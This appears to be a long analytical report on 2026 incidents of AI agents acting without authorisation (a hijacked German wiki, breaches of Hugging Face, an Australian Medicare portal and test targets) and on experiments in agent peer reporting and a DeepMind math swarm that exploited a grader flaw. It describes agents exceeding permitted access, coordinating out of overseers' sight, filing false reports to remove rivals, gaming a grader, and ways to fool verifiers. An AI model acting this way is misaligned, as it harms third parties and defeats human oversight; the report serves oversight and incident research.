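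The moderator noticed after nine days that something was wrong, but it was not recognised as the work of AI agents until late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, was searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents with Cormac Slade Byrd and two other researchers. They had started with the general question of whether there were any, and had asked the AI model Kimi K3 to suggest kinds of site to check.

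On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter described the evidence in the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The edits came at superhuman speed and dealt with the kind of technical questions developers use to train and test models. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly.

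Most of this evidence is weak on its own. Anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, and many companies rent computers from Microsoft. The staff visits are harder to explain away, since few people had any reason to look at a dormant German wiki. OpenAI removed the doubt a day later with a statement about "our agents", which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full. Without that admission, the researchers would have had a strong circumstantial case but no access to the records that could prove it.

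The date OpenAI itself found out is less clear. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks before publication. Reuters reports that the employees' visits came after the episode, but Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped after visits linked to OpenAI. If Fortune has the order right, somebody at the company probably knew in June. Four people also told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

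OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki by saying it had classified the two cases differently. According to SiliconANGLE, it treated Hugging Face as a security incident, which has an established procedure, and disclosed it the day after making the connection. It treated the wiki as another example of misaligned behaviour that it had already described in research and safety notes. The company conceded that this distinction is becoming harder to maintain, and that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing. The distinction also doesn't account for the burden on the moderator, who had to clean up thousands of edits regardless of how OpenAI classified them.

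Publication led to more discoveries because people now knew what to look for, as they had not in August. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, though much of it remains unconfirmed and nobody has tied it to a particular company. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) counts more than ten newly identified sites used by OpenAI's agents, based on six independent investigations, and says that the behaviour did not amount to hacking.

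### Australia, Anthropic and the length of the delays

On 18 June, during the busiest week on the wiki, an OpenAI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September, and the prime minister then made it public. CPO Magazine reports that the agent exploited what appeared to be a serious weakness in the health agency's systems, and that this is believed to be the first breach of a national government's system by an AI agent acting independently. Unless the agency had found the weakness itself, it had no reason during those 84 days to fix it or to check whether anyone else had used it.

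Anthropic disclosed its own case on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the breaches occurred during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest breach had therefore gone unreported for 91 to 120 days. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to look through its old test runs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the company's view that security needs to improve across the industry. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic later paused some of its training.

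| Incident and start | What happened next | Date | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | Victim cut off access | 13 July | 2 |
| | Victim told the public | 16 July | 5 |
| | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | 20 July | 9 |
| German wiki, 24 May | Moderator noticed apparent spam | 2 June | 9 |
| | Researchers recognised AI agents | late August | about 95 |
| | Researchers told the public | 4 September | 103 |
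| Medicare portal, 18 June | Australian government learned of it | 10 September | 84 |
| Anthropic's tests, April | Anthropic told the public | 30 July | 91 to 120 |

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face counts from the day agents entered its production systems. It would be 69 days if counted from 12 May, when an agent left the first note on the earlier message board inside OpenAI.

Detection took days when the victim had a security team and the intruder was stealing credentials. A volunteer moderator on an old wiki lacked the tools to detect AI agents and had no reason to suspect them. The long delays occurred when outsiders had to wait for a developer to search its own records, speak publicly, or both. An average of these delays would underestimate the average for all incidents, because the table omits incidents that nobody has found yet, and their delays are still growing.

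The developer plays a larger part in detecting these incidents than it would for an ordinary crime. OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, their tool logs and the list of which runs were active on which day. Hugging Face had only the traces left on its own servers, and the wiki researchers had only the agents' public posts and some server logs. The developer therefore has considerable influence over how likely it is to be penalised.

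### A test with a known base rate

These four cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many other runs there were or what happened in them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was able to estimate a rate for one cybersecurity test by examining all 122 logged runs. It found unauthorised actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%.

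According to OpenAI's account of the test, its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both involving real services outside the simulated network it was supposed to attack. In a letter to OpenAI about the incidents, Casar, a member of the US Congress, dates the Institute's disclosure to 4 August and notes that the task required neither action. Casar also mentions a separate incident identified by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates OpenAI's models.

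The 8% happens to match the base rate that *PreAct-Bench* had to take from figures on malicious user requests. At that rate, monitoring looks far more promising than in the earlier example with 100 harmful runs in a million, where only about 1% of the monitor's flags were correct. The same monitor, which catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, would raise about 11 flags on the Institute's 122 runs, roughly 10 of them correct.

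That figure does not carry over to the freight company's agent. The Institute was testing capable models on hacking tasks with open internet access, and agents doing office work presumably misbehave less often. The range of 4% to 15% is also too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol used something that another developer's agent had left exposed. Some of the ten cases may not count as violations, because nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The Institute lists this as a possible contributing cause.

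Base rates can vary greatly even within one evaluation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some OpenAI model had solved. A team that could read only some of the transcripts could have started with those from the unsolved tasks, where a given monitor's flags would also have been right more often.

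### Databases of incidents

Several outside organisations try to count agent incidents, but they have no power to penalise anyone, and their totals differ widely. The Loss of Control Observatory lists over 1,600 cases in 2026, while the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 since 2022. The Observatory's monthly rate is more than 300 times that of the Vienna database.

The Observatory draws its cases from posts on the social network X, so it can count an incident only if someone noticed odd behaviour and posted about it. This favours incidents that happen in front of a user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a typical one from 2024, in which Buck Shlegeris gave an agent access to a computer and it made changes that left the machine unusable. Searching these posts can pick up new kinds of misbehaviour quickly, including small incidents that no newspaper would report. It would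 not have found the break-in at Hugging Face, the wiki or the Medicare portal while they were happening, because no user was watching those agents.

The Observatory's total also cannot be used as a rate. It will rise if agents behave worse, but also if more people use them or if news about rogue agents makes people more willing to post. Dividing the total by the number of agent runs would help, but only the companies that run the agents know that number.

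A list of 30 cases in almost five years must come from a much stricter test of what counts, a narrower search, or both. It is short enough for someone to study each case and compare their causes. However, it can't reveal a trend, because it grows by only about one case every two months and a few additions would greatly change any year's total.

Databases also differ in what they treat as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* covers the whole wiki episode in a single entry. It uses cautious wording ("reportedly", "apparently linked"), records that OpenAI disputed the word "hacking", and directs readers to the researchers' evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries, three of which touch on the same episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024.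 *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says they began in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines them with the attack on Hugging Face. A chart of incidents by year based on these summaries would show the same episode in three different years.

Sources differ on the number of messages. Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE reports about 17,000 posts on the main wiki, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports about 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names. The differences are small and may come from what each source counts as a message. A total of cases is meaningful only if it states its unit, because a body that counted agents would record up to 3,700 cases, since one agent could have used several names, while a body that counted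 episodes would record one.

If two databases counted incidents the same way, comparing them could give an estimate of how many incidents both had missed. Suppose one holds 100 cases, another holds 30, and 10 cases appear in both. The second database has found a tenth of the first one's cases. If it finds a tenth of all cases, the true total is around 300, and both have missed around 180. This method assumes that the two databases find cases independently. If they followed the same news stories, they would share more cases and the estimate would be too low.

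### Sharing findings before they become news

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would have no power to penalise either. It would pass findings between organisations, which could make it more useful than another count of published cases. On 16 July Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had taken, and OpenAI had the records of the agents that took them. If Hugging Face had been able to send the traces in its logs to AI developers that day, OpenAI could have searched for them at once. Instead, OpenAI made the connection four days later, after an unrelated alert. More organisations might also have learned of the late-May sighting of the first message board through an exchange, if OpenAI had thought it worth sharing.

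The main difficulty with an exchange is setting a rule for what its members must submit. OpenAI's explanation of the wiki case shows how easily a company can classify an episode as something it need not report. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, Casar complained that the company had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but would not describe them or say how many there were.

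A submission also needs enough detail to be useful to others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends what an incident report should contain and which records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. It emphasises the tools an agent used and its written reasoning, both of which can help identify the cause. The Decoder reports that METR's own list of questions covers which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. METR acknowledges that answering them all could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

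A body that cannot penalise companies may find it easier to obtain candid reports, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to invite investigators in. But an investigator that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be lenient. METR writes that, while drafting, it was aware that its findings might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers again, and that this influenced some of its editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

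## An experiment in which agents report and remove one another

Agents on OpenAI's improvised message board could read about the attack on Hugging Face days before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Agents often work where no person is watching, and they see much of what other agents do. A platform could therefore detect more violations through peer reporting, in which agents report each other to an authority or platform. However, an agent might report a competitor that has done nothing wrong.

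The idea of agents that police other agents is at least a decade old. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, selected 37 research teams for AI safety grants. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the programme, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The Institute recommended $50,000 for a one-year project by Adrian Weller at the University of Cambridge. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Adrian Weller*, reproduces his summary. (The same text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents* (2023), but 2023 is only the date of the web page.)

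Weller proposed a layer of AI agents dedicated to policing other agents and reporting unusual or undesirable activity. These agents might set traps for offenders, and he planned to consider whether it would be wise to let them take corrective action themselves. He also planned to study simple models of agents that evolve and adapt. The only outputs Kumar lists are two workshops in 2016.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report their own competitors, whereas Weller's police would have formed a separate group. Ye and Steinhardt chose peer reporting because assigning a trusted monitor to every agent is hard to scale when many different parties deploy agents.

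### Three simulated competitions

Agents competed for a limited reward in each of the experiment's three settings. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on social media. Each round, 64 simulated users could each vote for one post, and an agent's reward was the number of votes it received. In the second, 16 to 64 chatbots competed in pairs to answer a user's request, and five simulated users picked the winner. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished in a lake that started with 3,000 fish. Each agent could catch up to 100 fish a round, and its catch was its reward.

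Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and terms, and the United Nations' code of conduct for fisheries. For example, the advertising agents were not allowed to make deceptive claims, and the fishing agents had to keep the fish stock healthy and be honest about their catches.

A run lasted up to 15 rounds, and each configuration had 8 runs with different random seeds. Half the agents in a run were "good" and half were "bad". Any agent could report any other, with a reason in its own words. The prompt told agents that everyone was responsible for reporting violations and that a report might get its target banned. Removal was the only sanction, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

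To score the results, Ye and Steinhardt used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge which agents had actually broken a rule. It read each agent's last three rounds, including the agent's written reasoning, and decided whether the latest round contained a clear violation. An agent with a clear violation in any round counted as a violator for the whole run, even if it was one of the good agents. The true and false positive rates here are based on removals instead of flags.

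Ye and Steinhardt created bad agents in two ways. The first, which imitates an accident in training, was to finetune (train further) an openly available model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. The examples were unrelated to the three settings, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents were copies of the same model finetuned on good advice and secure code, so finetuning alone could not explain any difference between the two groups.

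The second way imitates an owner who wants to win by any means. Ye and Steinhardt gave the model one of three prompts. The mildest ordered it to win at all costs and forget ethical constraints, but did not mention reporting. The next hinted that it might be able to use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the last told it outright to use the report tool for this. The good agents received a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations. The contrast between prompted agents is therefore somewhat artificial, since their instructions pushed the two groups in opposite directions. The finetuned agents are a more informative test because nobody told them to misuse anything.

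### Reports as a weapon

In the simplest mechanism, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, the platform removes any agent that another agent reports. The finetuned bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones, for example by inventing product features and user endorsements. In the advertising and chatbot settings, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, so the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

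Some bad agents wrote down their reasons for reporting others. One planned to report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Such reasoning was much more common among bad agents than among good ones, though an agent can have the same motive without writing it down. A few bad agents also used private messages to intimidate competitors or ask other agents to report a third party.

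In the fishery, by contrast, the finetuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports, and the Naive mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this difference to the agents acting strategically in all three settings. An advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor, whether or not that competitor broke a rule, while a fishing agent gains most from the removal of whoever is catching the most fish.

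The lake's fish stock grows fastest when the lake is half full, by 225 fish a round, or about 11 for each of the 20 agents. If all 20 took the maximum of 100, the fishery would collapse in the second round. A selfish agent therefore has good reason to report heavy fishers, who are also the agents breaking the rule on sustainability.

Agents may also have found it easier to report accurately in the fishery, because each could see every other agent's last catch, while a chatbot saw only its own opponent's answer. A higher rate of violations is a less likely explanation, because in a large sample of transcripts the judge found violations by 55% of fishing agents and 56% of chatbots. An agent that reported others at random would therefore have been right about equally often in the two settings.

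Prompted agents were less discriminating than finetuned ones. Even with the mildest prompt, they filed false reports in the fishery at a far higher rate, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

Agents built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, behaved in much the same way after the same finetuning, so the main finding does not depend on one model. In the advertising setting, doubling the finetuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led bad agents to file more false reports and good agents to file more accurate ones. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

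An AI model has sent at least one false report to a real authority, apparently without any strategy. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) describes it as the first known case of its kind.

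### Five ways to handle a report

The Naive mechanism fails because it treats an accusation as proof. Ye and Steinhardt compared it with four alternatives.

In the Checked mechanism, a verifier examines every report before the platform acts. The verifier is a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, because a large one would be too expensive to run on every report. It reads the rules, the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason, but not the accused agent's private reasoning, which a real platform would rarely have. It scores the report 0, 0.5 or 1, and the platform removes the accused agent only if the score is 1. This filters out many false reports, but the platform has to pay for every check, and an agent that files a false report loses nothing and can try again in the next round.

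Backfire adds a penalty for false reports. If the verifier rejects a report, the platform removes the agent that filed it. An honest agent that files one mistaken report therefore receives the same penalty as an agent that has repeatedly invented accusations.

RepVote gives more weight to agents whose earlier reports were right. Each agent has a reputation

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier upheld and f is the number that the verifier rejected. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 set the starting point, so a newcomer has a reputation of 2/3. When an agent files a report, the platform adds the agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score. The verifier examines the target only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, whereas reports from agents with bad records must accumulate first. After the check,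 the platform updates the reputation of every agent that contributed and resets the score.

An agent can cheat RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones, since each true report repairs some of the damage. One remedy is an asymmetric penalty, which multiplies f by a factor k, so that with k = 3 a false report counts three times as much as a true one. But an agent that keeps to a fixed mix will still settle at a stable reputation. EscRepVote, the fifth mechanism, therefore makes each false report cost more than the one before:

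ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose an agent has filed 10 valid and 10 false reports, and k = 3. Under the escalating rule the false reports count as 3 × 55 = 165, so its reputation is 12/178, or about 0.07. The three rules compare as follows:

| Penalty for false reports | Reputation | Reports from such agents needed to trigger a check | Valid reports needed to offset 10 false ones |
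|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 12/23 = 0.52 | 2 | 20 |
| Asymmetric | 12/43 = 0.28 | 3 | 60 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 12/178 = 0.07 | 10 | 330 |

The last column shows how many valid reports would bring the agent back to a newcomer's 2/3. The differences between the rules grow with the number of reports. An agent that files 300 reports can stay at 2/3 or above throughout with up to 100 false ones under the symmetric rule, 42 under the asymmetric rule and 9 under the escalating rule.

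The escalating rule also penalises honest agents that report often. Ye and Steinhardt prove that it drives reputation towards zero for any agent with a constant share of false reports, however small. They present this as protection against abuse, but the proof also applies to honest mistakes. If the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation will be about 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000, although its accuracy has not changed. Runs of 15 rounds are probably too short for this to matter much. A platform that operated for years would have to let old errors expire, or it would eventually ignore its most active honest reporters.

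Human law can distinguish mistaken reports from abusive ones by what the reporter knew. CNA notes that knowingly giving police a false report is generally a crime in Pennsylvania. EscRepVote cannot establish what an agent knew, so it relies on how often the verifier has rejected the agent's reports.

### Results across twelve combinations

Ye and Steinhardt tested four types of bad agent (one finetuned and three prompted) in each of three settings, making twelve combinations. For each mechanism, they plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the rounds passed and measured the area under the curve. They then divided this by the area that random removal would produce over the same range of false positive rates. Chance is therefore 1 on this normalised AUC, compared with 0.5 on the AUROC scale used for anomaly detectors.

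| Setting and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
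| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

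The Naive mechanism did worse than chance in five of the twelve combinations, so removing agents at random would have been fairer in those cases. With even a tiny verifier, the Checked mechanism beat Naive in eleven combinations and tied with it in the other.

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire's scores varied more. It scored best in five of the six combinations in which the prompt suggested or ordered abuse, because agents that file many false reports soon get themselves removed. But with finetuned chatbots it removed compliant agents faster than violators and scored 0.72, which was worse than chance and the lowest score in the table. Ye and Steinhardt attribute Backfire's false positives to honest mistakes by good agents and to errors by the verifier. EscRepVote avoids this problem because a false report only reduces the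 reporter's influence.

Backfire has a higher average score than EscRepVote over all twelve combinations, at about 3.0 compared with 2.8. The argument for EscRepVote is that it has no disastrous result in the table, and a platform seldom knows in advance what kind of bad agents it will attract.

The reputation system often reduced the amount of checking, but not always. EscRepVote's verifier processed less text than Checked's in 8 of the 12 combinations, with ratios ranging from 0.63 to 1.71. The highest ratio came from advertising agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports. Backfire's verifier processed less text than Checked's in 9 combinations, including one fishery test where it processed only 0.14 times as much.

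Small differences in the table mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of k using four seeds instead of eight, the standard setting, k = 3, scored 3.13 for chatbots told to win, compared with 3.93 in the main experiment. EscRepVote's lead over RepVote was smaller than that gap in eight of the ten combinations where it was ahead. Still, EscRepVote was ahead in ten of the twelve combinations, which is some evidence that escalation helps.

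The score can be misleading, because a mechanism can do well on it while removing few violators. If the curve is a straight line, the score is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A mechanism that removed 10% of violators and 1% of compliant agents would score 10. One that removed 90% of violators and 30% of compliant agents would score 3, but a platform with widespread fraud might well prefer it.

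### Good agents, bad agents and the judge

Half the agents in these simulations were bad, which is far more than most platforms would expect. If a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents, three quarters of the agents it removes are violators when half of all agents are violators, but only about 3% are when violators make up 1% of agents. The false positive rate would probably fall if there were fewer bad agents, because they file most of the false reports. A run with 5% bad agents would be a useful next test of how far it would fall.

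The division into good and bad agents is also imprecise. Ye and Steinhardt checked their judge against a stronger one, GPT-5.4 with detailed criteria, which found violations by 335 of 480 fishing agents. If half of those 480 were good agents, as in the simulated populations, at least 95 of the 240 good ones broke a rule. The platform could permanently remove any of them for one clear breach, with no appeal, and the removal would be scored as a success. Ye and Steinhardt suggest milder sanctions for future work, such as temporary suspension or limits on how often an agent can act. These would make mistakes less harmful but would also weaken the incentive to comply.

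The two judges agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the setting. GPT-5 mini missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the stronger judge found, and rarely flagged an agent that the stronger judge had cleared. Some of the removals counted as mistakes in the table were therefore probably justified. But both judges are OpenAI models and may make some of the same errors, which comparing them would not reveal.

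### Attacks outside the test

In four of the five mechanisms, the small verifier decides whether an accused agent stays. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target the verifier directly and that they did not test this. The verifier reads the reporter's stated reason, so an agent could write one designed to persuade or manipulate it. If that worked under EscRepVote, the platform would remove the competitor and record the report as valid, raising the attacker's reputation each time. Escalating penalties would not prevent this, because they apply only to reports that the verifier rejects.

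New accounts are another weakness. The populations in the experiment were fixed, so no agent could return under a new name. On an open platform, an agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.07 could register again and start at 2/3, where a single report from it would trigger a check. Lowering the starting reputation would make new accounts less useful to such agents, but the platform would also ignore reports from honest newcomers for longer.

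Agents might also accuse the same target together. Under RepVote and EscRepVote this would only trigger a check, and the verifier would still have to agree to the removal. A platform that let agents decide by vote would be more vulnerable to joint accusations. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that in a simulation by the startup Emergence, agents accepted false information from other agents without verifying it and voted to "kill" another agent. The account comes from the company's own researchers, but it illustrates why ten accusations may all repeat the same unverified claim.

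The mechanisms also depend on agents choosing to report. Some agents reported spontaneously in a Google DeepMind study described in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026), but many violations may go unreported. Ye and Steinhardt had to add a reminder to the chatbot prompt because agents in early trials concentrated on their answers and overlooked obvious violations by their opponents. They propose giving small rewards for accurate reports or requiring agents to regularly review a randomly chosen peer. Random assignment would also prevent an agent from picking its strongest rival, though the agent could still lie about the peer it was assigned.

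### Removal without deterrence

The experiment measures incapacitation, meaning how well a platform can remove violators. It does not establish that the threat of removal made any agent behave better. Agents saw a list of banned agents each round, but not who had reported them or why. The reporting instructions mentioned no penalty for false reports, so an agent under Backfire had little chance to learn that a rejected report would end its run. A platform could announce such penalties in advance, as systems whose public rules set penalties do, and then measure whether false reports declined.

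In one version of the abstract of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt call their mechanisms "scalable levers" for shaping agents' behaviour. The version on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, has "promising levers" instead. The second wording fits the evidence better, because the largest simulation had 64 agents and the scores did not measure the agents' own conduct.

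*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) offers some evidence on deterrence from a different simulated market, in which AI agents write product listings and sometimes invent claims about what they sell. Sellers that fabricated claims lost reputation and sales. When Yu paired this penalty with a step in which sellers reflected on their losses, the sellers removed claims they could not support. The effect held for every model tested, but merely stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same behaviour. If that result holds elsewhere, a platform that wants to deter agents will need to ensure that they notice each penalty and connect it to what they did.

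## Cheating, whistleblowing and hotlines for agents

Ye and Steinhardt told their agents that a report could get a competitor banned. In a Google DeepMind experiment earlier in 2026, agents could not ban anyone. About a quarter of them still objected when others began to cheat, but their objections had no effect. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, many agents recognised that they were acting outside their task, but none of them told a human. In September, two hotlines opened for agents to report such behaviour.

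### A swarm that learned to cheat

According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems, ranging from simple ones to unproved conjectures. All the agents ran on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automatic grader checked each submission. The agents were instructed not to cheat and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt to get round the checks and give it zero credit.

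Agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library of every accepted proof. They could also send bug reports and grievances to the organisers through a feedback channel.

In the first 57 minutes of the run, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a worthless proof as a real one. Other agents learned the trick from the library and later from private messages, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

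A monitor that tracked only the success rate might have missed the change. The swarm went from one accepted proof every 92 seconds to one every 48, a plausible pace for 100 agents that share their results. The problems they were solving were a better clue. The last 34 presumably included the unproved conjectures, so a complete set of solutions should have alarmed anyone who knew what was on the list.

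DeepMind sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Did not learn of the flaw before the problems ran out |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 (63%) objected and 14 used it. That ratio is encouraging, but it comes from one run in which agents read each other's posts, so their decisions were not independent. According to Davide Paglieri, the study's lead author, quoted in Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*, more and more agents joined the "resistance" after one of them spoke out publicly. The resistance grew as fast as the cheating had. If the first objector had kept quiet, the share of whistleblowers might have been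 much lower.

Some converts had watched worthless proofs pass the grader and enter the library, and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. They knew the size of the penalty, but it no longer deterred them because they now thought the probability of receiving it was close to zero. Others converted after repeatedly losing to cheats. A problem left the pool once the grader had accepted a solution, so an agent halfway through a genuine proof could lose all its work if a worthless one was accepted first.

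### What the whistleblowers did

One agent, prover-beta, privately warned other agents and filed formal bug reports demanding disqualifications. It also went on strike, writing in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity was restored. Another, prover-rho, announced on the public board that it had reported the flaw and that the event was "a sham". A third, prover-phi, asked the organisers to take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. It had also guessed that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, so it might have behaved differently in ordinary work.

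Several whistleblowers sent the organisers proposals for fixing the grader, as did some of the converts, which had used the flaw themselves. An enforcement body that ignored reports from offenders would have missed some accurate ones.

None of this stopped the cheating. The agents observed and flagged the violations, but nobody read the feedback channel during the run, verified the flags or imposed a sanction. The agents themselves could not dispute a solution, remove a false proof from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

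Someone reading the channel would still have had less than 27 minutes to understand a report, check it and pause the grader. A faster arrangement would automatically keep a disputed proof out of the library until a person had looked at it. But an agent could then hold up a competitor's honest work by disputing it, much as the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations used false reports to remove competitors.

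### Graduated sanctions

DeepMind's researchers recommend "graduated sanctioning and conflict-resolution" for such swarms. Both are among the eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She studied communities that had managed a shared resource for centuries, such as Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. The members, or guards who answered to them, watched for violations. A first offence usually brought a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences brought larger ones, up to banishment in some villages. Members took disputes to a cheap local forum.

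A small first penalty can be enough, according to Ostrom, because most people in these communities would keep a rule as long as they believed that others were keeping it too. A token fine shows the offender that someone is watching, and everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying. It also does little damage if the accusation was mistaken.

The converts fit this account well, since they dropped the rule after seeing others break it without consequence. If the organisers had publicly rejected one of the first false proofs, some of the converts might have stayed honest, but the most determined exploiters would probably still have cheated.

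In a swarm like DeepMind's, the mildest sanction could be withholding credit for a disputed proof until someone has checked it. An agent with one confirmed false proof could lose credit for that proof, an agent with several could be temporarily barred from submitting, and only a persistent offender would be removed.

Ostrom's villagers, however, expected to live beside each other for decades. An agent in a run that lasts less than 90 minutes has little to lose from later punishment unless its record follows it into later runs. There is also little time to escalate sanctions when agents can produce 34 false proofs in 27 minutes. The first sanction would therefore have to remove the gain from cheating, because the problems would already be gone by the time a warning arrived.

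The researchers also recommend giving agents communication channels that humans and other agents can audit. Clark sees this as perhaps the most useful lesson, because agents without an official channel tend to improvise one, as they did on OpenAI's servers and on the German wiki. But cheating can spread through official channels too. In DeepMind's run it spread first through the shared library, and the grader's approval made each false proof look legitimate.

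### Silence during the Hugging Face attack

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's agents for cases where an agent had considered alerting humans to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, and none of those agents alerted anyone. (Diario Popular gives the number as five or six.) Six is less than 0.5% of the transcripts, nearly all of which came from agents that had used the message board.

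One agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided this was not its task. Another observed that it had no user to notify. Agents that made such remarks did not then look for a way to reach someone. A few treated the message board itself as the authority. One of them saw a private key in a log and posted an urgent call for containment on the board.

Members of the board did sometimes restrain one another. An agent with access to email credentials asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied, even though the agents were taking part in a break-in.

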